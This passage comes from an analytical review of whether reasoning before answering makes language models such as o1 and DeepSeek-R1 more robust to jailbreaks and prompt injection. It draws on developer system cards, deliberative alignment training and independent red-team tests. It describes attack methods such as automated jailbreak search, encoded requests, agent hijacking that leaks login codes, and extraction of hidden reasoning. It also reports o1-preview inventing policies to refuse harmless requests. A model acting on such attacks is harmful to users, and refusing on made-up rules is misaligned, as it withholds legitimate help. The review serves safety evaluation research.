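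Thinking might also help with the first three conditions. A model can use its trace to separate the parts of its context, for example by writing "this sentence comes from the web page, not from the user." It could also recall a rule that it would otherwise have overlooked. OpenAI's experiments did not test these possibilities, so the paper's evidence covers only the fourth condition and doesn't rule out a benefit for the others.

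### A risk with every token

The simplest argument for harm is that a longer trace contains more places for something to go wrong. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, put it mathematically. Choose a set of forbidden tokens, such as the words of a secret. Suppose that at every position, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability *p* of being forbidden. Then the model gets past one position safely with probability at most 1 − *p*, and past *L* positions with probability at most (1 − *p*)^*L*. The chance of at least one forbidden token is therefore at least

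1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

With *p* = 0.0001, this comes to 1% for a trace of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The formula resembles the one for repeated jailbreak attempts, but it doesn't require independence, because *p* is a minimum that holds regardless of the preceding tokens.

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether *p* has a minimum large enough to matter. Language models rarely give any token a probability of exactly zero, but if the minimum is one in a trillion, the bound for 16,000 tokens is only about one in 60 million. Many systems also discard very improbable tokens before sampling, which can make the minimum zero.

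The risk per token is probably not constant either. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters kept about 90% of its traces clean at 100 tokens and under 20% at 16,000. A constant *p* of about 0.001 fits the first figure but would leave practically no clean traces at 16,000 tokens. To leave 20% clean at that length, *p* would have to be about 0.0001, but then 99% should have been clean at 100 tokens. So unless the second figure was close to zero, the average risk per token fell as the traces grew. This would happen if some prompts cause a slip almost immediately while others rarely cause one, or if a model became less likely to slip once its trace had identified the attack.

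If a researcher cuts the same trace at 100 tokens and at 1,000, the longer piece has at least as many slips, whatever the value of *p*, because it contains the shorter one. But a model may write a different trace at high effort than at low effort, starting from the first word, so the longer trace could be safer.

Whether a forbidden token in a trace causes harm also depends on what the attacker wants. As Wu and colleagues point out, someone who plants instructions in a web page usually wants to change the model's final answer, and gains little if the trace merely mentions them. If the attacker wants a secret or a dangerous recipe and can read the trace, the disclosure itself is the harm. A careful model may even disclose a secret by reminding itself not to reveal it. In the quiz game from earlier, a model that writes "today's answer is Lisbon, which I must not reveal" in its trace has correctly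 decided to withhold the answer, but it loses the game because the trace contains it.

Hiding the trace removes most of this risk, with two exceptions. Some models can use tools while they reason, for example to send a message or fetch a file, and a bad tool call takes effect before the final answer. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. Participants in a public competition did so at least ten times with each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

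### Building on an early error

A model builds on the text it has already written, so one bad step can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. However, those models answered first and explained afterwards, while a reasoning model reasons before it answers.

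Later papers differ on which models are most affected by their own earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long runs of simple steps, in which they looked up numbers and added them to a running total. Errors in the record made further errors more likely. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which summarises that work, the effect did not depend on model size and disappeared when the model used its thinking mode. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the effect grows with size, but it studied false statements within a single response, so the two studies measure different things.

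The result for thinking mode weakens the argument for harm, but less than it might seem to, because the errors in that experiment were arithmetical. Training on mathematics rewards a model for fixing such errors, but not for reconsidering a bad decision about whether a request is acceptable.

*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to safety. It proposes that a hostile prompt could "convince" the model to comply at any reasoning step. This is a conjecture to explain the paper's results, and it doesn't account for the chance that each step also gives the model to notice the attack.

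As an invented example, suppose that at each step a reasoning trace leaning towards refusal switches to compliance with probability *a*, and one leaning towards compliance switches back with probability *b*. After many steps, the share leaning towards compliance settles at *a*/(*a* + *b*), wherever it began. If *a* is 1% and *b* is 9%, the share settles at 10%. Reasoning then makes a model that would otherwise have complied half the time much safer, but makes one that would never have complied a little less safe. If *a* and *b* are equal, the share drifts to 50%, so any model that started below that becomes less safe. If *b* is zero, traces never switch back to refusal and compliance becomes almost certain, as in the argument about risk per token.

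There is some evidence that longer reasoning makes models less sensitive to accidental changes in wording. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) slightly reworded problems and measured how much the output changed. The change shrank with more reasoning steps, up to 16, but levelled off above zero. The paper's mathematical analysis also finds that some change would remain with unlimited steps. However, an attacker's text pushes a model in a particular direction, which accidental changes don't do.

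### Doing the attacker's task better

Some attacks fail because the model isn't capable enough to do what the attacker wants. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, complied with only 3% of the prompts encoded in Base64. Its response was unclear in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not understand the encoding. If reasoning makes a model better at puzzles, it should also make the model better at following a complicated planted instruction.

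In one OpenAI experiment, an attacker tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer to a sum. The attack failed when the model did very little thinking, which OpenAI attributes to the model having too little computation to follow the attacker's pattern. The attack succeeded more often with somewhat more thinking and almost always failed with much more. An attack that only asks for the number 42 doesn't need this computation, so OpenAI's explanation gives no reason to expect its success rate to rise at first.

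Greater capability can also help defend a model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4, did worse against role-play attacks. Under one popular script, it complied with 97% of prompts, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, or attackers will exploit abilities that the safeguards lack. A reasoning model that checks requests in its own trace meets part of this requirement, because it can decode any encoded request that it understands well enough to answer. Its safety training determines whether it uses that ability to check requests.

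### Predictions

The arguments give different predictions for three contrasts that researchers can test.

| Condition | Expected effect of longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| Clear rules | Attacks fail more often, possibly after an initial rise if the attacker's task is hard |
| Ambiguous rules | Little change, because the attacker can look for cases the rules don't settle |
| Hidden trace, no tools | Only the final answer matters, so slips that the model corrects do no harm |
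| Visible trace | More disclosure of secrets and dangerous details, even if the final answer improves |
| Strong safety training | The model uses the extra steps to recognise attacks and return to refusing |
| Weak safety training | No gain, or a loss if the model talks itself into complying |

These conditions interact. When the rule is clear and the trace is visible, reasoning can make a model reveal a secret less often in its answer but more often in its trace. A study would then report a gain if it scored only the answer and a loss if it scored the trace.

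The strength of safety training should matter less when the prompt states the rule. A distilled R1 model learned little about which requests to refuse, but if a developer tells it to ignore any instructions inside a document, it only has to apply that rule. More thinking should then help it resist prompt injection but do little for its handling of harmful requests. Teaching it to reason about safety might take few examples. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports refusal rates above 95% after adding only 50 such examples to a small model's training.

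## What the developers reported about their own models

In o1's December 2024 system card, OpenAI claims that o1 resists known jailbreaks better because it can reason about safety policies when it receives a risky prompt. Its evidence is mostly a comparison with GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning stage. DeepSeek later compared R1 with its own non-reasoning model, and R1 did worse.

### o1 compared with GPT-4o

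OpenAI ran GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 on the same tests. Except on StrongREJECT, each score is the share of acceptable responses.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, challenging set | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| Toxic conversations from real users (WildChat) | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| Harmless requests, standard set | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
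| Harmless requests that look suspicious (XSTest) | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Jailbreaks found in ChatGPT traffic | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Public jailbreaks added to standard requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

o1 handled harmful requests better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless ones, so it was not simply more cautious. GPT-4o was already close to a perfect score on several of the tests. The big differences are on the challenging set, the human testers' jailbreaks and above all StrongREJECT, a public benchmark.

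*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024), an OpenAI paper from the same month, describes StrongREJECT as 60 forbidden requests, each rewritten with 35 jailbreak techniques, for a total of 2,100 prompts. OpenAI scores it with goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model's responses were to the 10% of techniques that worked best against it on each request, or three or four out of 35. A model that resists 31 of the 35 techniques can therefore still score close to zero on that request.

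Human reviewers graded GPT-4o's responses to all 2,100 prompts from 1 (no help to the attacker) to 5 (maximum help). The average was 1.335, about 8% of the way up the scale, so GPT-4o's score of 0.22 does not mean that 78% of the attempts succeeded.

The final o1 did worse than o1-preview on StrongREJECT, and slightly worse on the challenging requests, the human testers' jailbreaks and XSTest. Yet its AIME scores had shown that it was much better at reasoning. If better reasoning were enough to make a model more robust, o1 should have done better than o1-preview on these robustness tests.

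The StrongREJECT drop may not be real, however. With 60 requests, a gap of 0.12 equals about seven requests going from completely safe to completely unsafe. Guan and colleagues got the opposite order on the same benchmark, with 0.66 for o1-preview and 0.88 for o1. Their GPT-4o score also differed, at 0.37. They do not explain the differences, though OpenAI had warned in the system card that scores could vary with system updates and the model's final parameters. Both sets of results put o1-preview and o1 well ahead of GPT-4o, but together they don't show which of the two was more robust.

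An appendix to the system card comes closer to separating the effect of reasoning from that of safety training. OpenAI ran the standard harmful requests on "pre-mitigation" models, research versions without the additional safety training given to the released models. The pre-mitigation o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o in nine of 12 categories and no better in the other three. For sexually exploitative content, 57% of its responses were safe, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. The released o1-preview scored at least 97% in every category.

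The pre-mitigation version of o1 already scored at least 96% in every category, and OpenAI does not say why it was so much safer than the pre-mitigation version of o1-preview. The tests also used plain requests, not jailbreaks. Still, the ability to reason did not make o1-preview cautious without safety training.

### Human attackers, secrets and invented rules

The jailbreak tests in the table were static. OpenAI also let people attack o1 on a public site run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, where they could change their approach after each failure. They tried to obtain violent content, self-harm content and malicious code. About 6% of text attempts succeeded against o1, compared with 3.5% against GPT-4o. For attempts that combined images and text, the rates were 5% for o1 and 4% for GPT-4o. For malicious code, they were 5% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o.

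OpenAI's explanation is that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once a jailbreak got past its refusals. For violence and self-harm, an attempt succeeded only if an automatic classifier rated the response as severe enough, and more of o1's answers met that threshold. If this is right, o1 may have refused at least as often as GPT-4o, but its answers were more harmful when it did not refuse. OpenAI does not report how many attempts each model faced, so the small differences may also reflect who was attacking and how hard they tried.

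Outside testers talked to o1 and GPT-4o side by side without knowing which was which. In conversations where at least one response seemed unsafe, they rated o1 safer 60% of the time and GPT-4o safer 28% of the time. When they preferred GPT-4o, o1's extra detail was again one of the reasons.

o1 was also better at keeping secrets. In one test, OpenAI's system message told the model to act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answer, and the user tried to trick it. o1 kept the answer back 95% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. o1 never gave a user a password from its system message, while GPT-4o protected it 85% of the time. But when the system message banned a phrase and a developer's message tried to elicit it, o1 held out less often than GPT-4o, 70% against 82%. OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of conflicting instructions, so it's unclear how much reasoning contributed to any of this.

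Reasoning also caused some unwarranted refusals. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 102,000 of o1-preview's responses for signs of deception, and found 91 (less than 0.1%) in which the model had made up a policy and withheld something because of it. In one published example, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university. The model's reasoning cited universities' warnings about cheating with AI and concluded that writing the plan would be "doping", so the model refused. The monitor was designed to detect deception rather than over-refusal in general, so it may have missed other unwarranted refusals.

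### How deliberative alignment works

Guan and colleagues describe the safety training behind these models. They argue that earlier chat models failed partly because they had to answer instantly and partly because they had to infer the rules from many labelled examples. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the safety specification and trains it to reason about that text before answering.

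The specification has a policy for each category of risk, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. Each policy sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse, and those that need a "safe completion", such as a supportive reply to someone in distress. A detailed policy is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, so OpenAI could not fit all of them into every prompt.

OpenAI gives translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish as one example of a harmless request that a model might wrongly refuse. The policy on illicit behaviour forbids instructions for making weapons, but it allows the model to translate or summarise text. The following account of the training uses OpenAI's steps, but the responses to this request are invented.

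1. **Generation.** OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model the request, the detailed policy on illicit behaviour, short versions of the other policies, and an instruction to cite the relevant passages before answering. One trace might find the rule about weapons, then the exception for translation, and end with the Spanish sentence. Another might stop at the rule about weapons and refuse.
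2. **Filtering.** A second reasoning model, the judge, reads the policy and scores each trace and answer several times. OpenAI uses the lowest score, because a single reading may miss a problem, and keeps only the high-scoring examples. The refusal should score badly, since the policy allows translation.
3. **Supervised fine-tuning.** OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt. This leaves the bare request, a trace that cites the policy, and the Spanish sentence. By learning to imitate many such examples, the model learns to recall the relevant rules without seeing them.
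4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answers safety-related prompts without the policy, and the judge, which still has it, scores the answers. Translating the sentence earns a higher reward than refusing. The judge cannot see the trace at this stage.

People do not write any of the traces or answers. Some prompts come with a label for the ideal response, from a person or another model, but the judge is given it only as another AI's opinion and must state whether it agrees.

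In its announcement of o1, OpenAI promised not to train the trace to comply with its policies, but also said it had taught the model to reason about them. This account partly resolves that tension. Guan and colleagues hid the trace from the judge during reinforcement learning to reduce the risk of encouraging deceptive reasoning. In the supervised stage, though, the model learned to imitate traces that the judge had already approved, so OpenAI did train the trace on its policies, through imitation rather than reward. OpenAI used the judge's reward in training o1 and the later o3-mini, but not o1-preview.

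Guan and colleagues also print part of a real trace, in which o1 responds to a request to translate a crude sexual sentence. o1 first writes that the policy bans this kind of content, then brings up the exception for translation but writes that it may not apply. It then returns to the wording of the exception and translates the sentence.

### Results and ablations

The clearest improvement was on harmless tasks involving forbidden text, such as translating or analyzing it. In a test of these tasks, GPT-4o complied 28% of the time, o1-preview 72% and o1 89%.

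The prompts in StrongREJECT often combine several tricks, which sometimes caused OpenAI's automatic grader to make mistakes. A team of 35 people therefore graded the responses of four models by hand.

| Model | Reasoning stage | Goodness@0.1 | Average grade (1 is safest, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 0.92 | 1.020 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 0.90 | 1.047 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.35 | 1.335 |
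| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | 0.08 | 1.667 |

o1 came first, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost level with it. The three models without a reasoning stage ranged from 0.08 to 0.90, so other differences between models can matter at least as much as reasoning does. GPT-4o happens to be a fairly weak point of comparison.

Some of the other comparisons were uneven. o1 followed OpenAI's guidelines for replying to people at risk of self-harm 92% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4o and 1% for o1-preview. But OpenAI had changed its guidelines for safe completions after releasing o1-preview, and had not trained either older model on the new version.

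Guan and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing parts of the training to see which ones mattered. They used a variant of o1-mini, a smaller model, with a reduced training setup. They trained four versions, with safety data in both the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, only in the supervised stage, only in reinforcement learning, or in neither. The version with safety data in both stages did much better than the one with none at avoiding disallowed content, following the style guidelines and resisting jailbreaks. The versions with safety data in only one stage fell in between. In this setup, safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

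The researchers also gave the version with no safety training summaries of the safety policies in its prompt, because the full texts would not fit. It did worse than the fully trained version, and in many cases worse than the version with safety data only in the supervised stage. However, the trained versions had learned from detailed policies.

Safety training also made the models cite the right policy more often. On prompts that called for a refusal, the fully trained version cited it in 75% of its traces, compared with 27% for the version without safety training. For safe completions, the figures were 91% and 21%.

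The ablation shows that reasoning works much better with safety training than without it. It doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributes, because every version in the experiment reasons before answering. To measure that, OpenAI would have needed to train another version on the same requests and answers with the reasoning traces removed.

### Languages and encodings missing from the safety data

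In another experiment, Guan and colleagues tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. They trained a model on the safety data without any encoded or non-English examples, and compared it with a model trained on all the safety data and a model with no safety training.

For the encoding test, the developers disguised each of 250 forbidden requests in several ways, such as encoding it in Base64. A request counted as a pass only if the model refused every disguised version. For the language test, they translated jailbreak prompts and counted refusals.

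| Safety training | Encoded requests | Translated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 44% |
| English only, no encodings | 97% | 69% |
| Full data | 95% | 68% |

Removing the examples made no measurable difference. This fits the idea that a reasoning model can decode a disguised request in its trace and then judge it like an ordinary one. It suggests that a model that tends to refuse harmful requests in plain English also tends to refuse those it has decoded itself.

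The models had still seen other languages and encodings elsewhere in their training, so only the combination with safety was new. The experiment also had no model that answers immediately for comparison, so it can't show that the behavior transferred because of the reasoning trace. Even with the full data, the models did not refuse nearly a third of the translated jailbreaks.

### DeepSeek's evaluation of R1

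The *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter it runs on its own service. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) described DeepSeek as the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models.

The report starts with six public benchmarks, covering direct harmful requests, social bias, over-refusal and other risks. With the filter, R1's average safety score was 95.0 out of 100, compared with 93.6 for o1 and 92.2 for GPT-4o. Without the filter, R1's average was 85.9. HarmBench is the only benchmark with a separate figure for the unfiltered model, and it accounts for the whole drop. R1's score there fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result to requests that involve copyright, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

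When DeepSeek scored only R1's answers and not its reasoning traces, the unfiltered HarmBench score rose from 35.0 to 58.0. This suggests that in almost a quarter of cases the trace, which users can also read, contained unsafe material that the answer did not.

DeepSeek also wrote its own test, with 20 questions on each of 28 risks, each in both Chinese and English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o labelled each response as unsafe, safe or a rejection, and agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time on a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232.

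| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreaks | Rejected, plain questions | Rejected, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
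| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |

Without the filter, jailbreaks raised R1's rate of unsafe responses by 61 percentage points, far more than for any other model in the table. With the filter, R1 rejected 87% of the jailbreak prompts outright and did better on them than on plain questions, perhaps because the jailbreak templates contain more of the words that make the filter check a conversation. DeepSeek does not separately report how often the filter blocks harmless requests.

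The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so R1 with its filter is the fairer comparison with o1. DeepSeek presumes that strict filtering also explains why o1 rejected so many questions, but it could not test o1 outside OpenAI's system.

DeepSeek rates R1 without the filter as moderately safe, on a par with GPT-4o, and R1 with the filter as "superior". The first rating is reasonable for plain questions and fits the results of a 50-language version of the test, where R1 got 74.2% of the available safety points and GPT-4o got 75.2%. But it is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak results, where R1 gave unsafe responses almost three times as often as GPT-4o. DeepSeek is more candid elsewhere in the paper, acknowledging that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. OpenAI similarly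 found that o1's failures were more detailed than GPT-4o's.

### What else differs between the models

Neither company's comparison isolates the effect of reasoning before answering. o1 and GPT-4o also differ in their training data and safety training, and possibly in size. If o1 resists more jailbreaks, the cause could be the reasoning, the new safety training or both.

The comparison between R1 and DeepSeek-V3 is better controlled, because both were built from the same base model and so share its size and initial training text, but DeepSeek trained them differently after that. R1 had only a short period of reinforcement learning for harmlessness, so weak safety training could explain its results as well as reasoning could. DeepSeek also does not specify whether GPT-4o was given R1's traces when it judged the jailbreak responses. This could matter, because including the trace lowered R1's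 score on HarmBench by 23 points.

o1 did better than GPT-4o, but R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning alone can't explain both results unless its effect depends on how the developer trained the model.

The companies also chose their own tests. OpenAI graded many responses against its own policies, which o1 had learned to recall and GPT-4o had not. This is a fair test of whether the training worked, but it gives o1 an advantage when used to measure safety in general. Public benchmarks and human reviewers reduce this problem, as does DeepSeek's use of results from HELM, an independent testing platform, for four of its six benchmarks, but each company still decides which results to publish. Most of the jailbreaks were also static, and the results of OpenAI's one public contest with human attackers did not favour o1 overall.

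OpenAI has a partial reply to the objection that too much differs between the models. Guan and colleagues varied the amount of computation o1 could use for its reasoning trace, keeping everything else unchanged, and its StrongREJECT score rose with more computation. Its results on over-refusal and most of the style guidelines stayed roughly flat, which they attributed to those tests being easier.

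### OpenAI's explanations since o1

In August 2025, when OpenAI published the results of a joint evaluation with Anthropic, it still presented GPT-5's better resistance to misuse as a benefit of reasoning.

By 2026, OpenAI gave a different explanation. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, attributes the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks to "new robustness safety training techniques". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreaks that ask for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and again credits new training techniques.

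This doesn't mean that OpenAI has changed its mind about reasoning. Deliberative alignment is a training technique too, and the new techniques may also work through the reasoning trace. GPT-5.6 Sol was also a reasoning model, so a reasoning stage alone cannot explain Astra's lead over it.

Jailbreak resistance did not improve steadily in later models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI considered them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks, so greater capability had not prevented the regressions.

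## Independent tests of o1, R1 and their successors

Outside researchers began testing R1 within days of its release, and most of them found it easier to misuse than OpenAI's reasoning models. But most of these tests compare finished products that differ in many ways. The few that compare closely related models have produced conflicting results on whether the reasoning model is less safe.

### The Cisco and Pennsylvania test

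On 31 January 2025, the networking company Cisco published a test by researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had recently bought. They drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. Against R1, the program found a jailbreak for every request, an attack success rate of 100%. This rate is the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, not the share of attempts that worked.

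News reports mostly compared this result with OpenAI's. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gave a rate of 26% for o1-preview and no figure for any other model. The team also attacked four models without a reasoning stage, which SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their rates ranged from 36% to 96%. The two reasoning models therefore had the best and worst results of the six, and one of the other four did almost as badly as R1.

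A rate of 96% means that 48 of the 50 requests succeeded, two fewer than against R1. That difference could easily be due to chance, because if two equally weak models resisted two requests between them, the same model would resist both about half the time. Fifty requests are also too few to reliably separate o1-preview, against which 13 succeeded, from the best of the ordinary models, against which 18 did. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

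Cisco checked whether the models refused, and describes R1's failures as "affirmative" answers, so the test doesn't measure how useful those answers would be to a criminal. Cisco also doesn't say how many tries the program had for each request, or whether R1 was running behind DeepSeek's filter. The filter could matter a great deal, since in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test 86% of responses were unsafe without it and 4% with it.

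Cisco sells protection against such attacks. In its post, it recommends that businesses buy third-party guardrails and says the test's method resembles the one in its AI Defense product. Its result for R1 is still believable, given DeepSeek's figure of 86%. Cisco is less convincing when it suggests that R1's training methods, including reinforcement learning, chain of thought and distillation, may have compromised its safety. The model with the lowest rate in the test, o1-preview, also learned its chain of thought through reinforcement learning. Distillation produced only the smaller models, so it can't explain R1's failures.

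### US government evaluations

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing R1, an updated R1 called R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek-V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

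CAISI also tested agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, for "hijacking", its term for prompt injection against an agent. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the original R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models. DeepSeek-V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in none, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. All of these tests took place in a simulated environment.

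A reasoning stage cannot explain gaps this wide, because the models on both sides can reason before they answer. Safety training is a more likely cause, along with any filters around the American models. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so they had no filter.

The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Secretary of Commerce used the results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This may have influenced which measurements NIST emphasised, though it doesn't make them wrong.

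CAISI (2026) later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but published results only on its capability and cost. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and cited an independent index that did not show the widening gap CAISI reported between American and Chinese models.

DeepSeek V4 does appear in a security test from that July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), as a comparison for an open-weight model from another Chinese company. From 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, CAISI used whichever worked best against each model. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it probably more robust to hijacking than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4. When a program tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for less time than the closed American models did. The American models ran with their companies'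 external safeguards on, while the open-weight models had none.

CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each model gave in response to malicious requests about cyberattacks. The most effective jailbreak on GLM-5.2 tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses. A test that only counts refusals, as Cisco's largely did, would miss this loss of detail.

### What comparisons between products can show

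A company choosing a model for a customer-service tool needs tests like these, provided that they cover the version it would use, with the same filter or lack of one. If an attack succeeds against R1 but fails against another model, the company has a reason to prefer the other model or add safeguards, whatever the cause of the difference.

These tests can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in their safety training, as they did in the developers' own comparisons. When two possible causes vary together, which statisticians call confounding, the result can't be attributed to either one. Testing more requests gives a more precise estimate of the gap between the models but doesn't separate the two causes.

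Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences unrelated to reasoning. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with its distilled version, R1-70b. They also tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that came after o1. GPT-4o judged whether responses were safe. Two of the researchers worked at Cisco, which partly funded the study.

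| Test | Llama 3.3 | R1-70b | V3 | R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies, safe responses | 52.9% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 51.6% | 70.1% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks, safe responses | 27.1% | 22.3% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 80.9% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code, safe responses | 70.4% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 49.6% | 95.4% |
| Phishing conversations, no attack made | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
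| Jailbreaks, attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% | 84.6% | 73.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompt injection, attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% | 34.3% | 40.2% | 15.5% |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 96.8% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.8% |

o3-mini was the safest model on every test, at the cost of refusing a few more harmless requests. Since it reasons before answering, as R1 does, its lead is further evidence that something other than the reasoning stage made R1 weak. Even o3-mini gave way to more than half of the jailbreaks.

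### R1 and DeepSeek-V3

R1 was safer than V3 on the broad set of policy violations and against jailbreaks, but less safe on the cybersecurity tests and against prompt injection. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a wide-ranging study of R1's behaviour, found a clearer disadvantage for R1, which gave harmful responses to 30% of 200 plain HarmBench requests, compared with 18% for V3. Half of the difference came from questions about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where R1 gave harmful responses to 13 of 28 and V3 to one. The two models were much closer on harassment, cybercrime and misinformation.

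There are now three jailbreak tests of this pair, including DeepSeek's own, and they don't agree on which model is weaker.

| Test | Jailbreaks used | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Templates from a large collection | 85.9% | 36.4% |
| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | Prompts that R1 wrote | 72.5% | 66.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | A public test set | 73.9% | 84.6% |

The tests used different requests, and the second used a classifier called Llama Guard as the judge instead of GPT-4o. The second test's gap of 6.5 points could also be due to chance, since it used only 200 requests. The other two gaps are large and in opposite directions, so the choice of jailbreaks may matter more than any general difference between the models. How well a model resisted plain requests also did not reliably predict how well it resisted disguised ones. Google's small Gemma 2 model gave a harmful response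 to one of the 200 plain requests, but to 73% of them after R1 had rewritten them as jailbreaks.

Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret. R1 and V3 share only their starting point, V3-Base, although *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls V3 the "base counterpart" of R1. R1 never had V3's safety training, so if it refuses less than V3, learning to reason need not be the cause.

A more consistent finding was that successful attacks could do more harm when the model reasoned. Zhou and colleagues took questions that both models in a pair had answered unsafely and had two reward models score how helpful the answers were. The reasoning model scored higher in both pairs, with more detailed and better organised answers. In the phishing conversations, Llama 3.3 graded the attackers' social skills from 0 to 5. R1 averaged 2.89 against V3's 2.17, and R1-70b averaged 1.96 against 1.61 for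 Llama 3.3 itself. Automatic graders may partly reward length, but OpenAI and DeepSeek had made similar observations about their own models. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore pose different risks.

### Distilled models and their starting points

Comparing a distilled model with the model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. Both have the same size, initial training and early safety training, but the distilled model is also fine-tuned on R1's examples, which adds the reasoning stage.

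Zhou and colleagues conclude that R1-70b was less safe than Llama 3.3 in all their safety tests, but by their own figures, jailbreaks succeeded less often against R1-70b (75% of the time) than against Llama 3.3 (82%). The researchers saw reasoning models identify a danger in the trace and then answer fairly safely in some cases but comply anyway in others.

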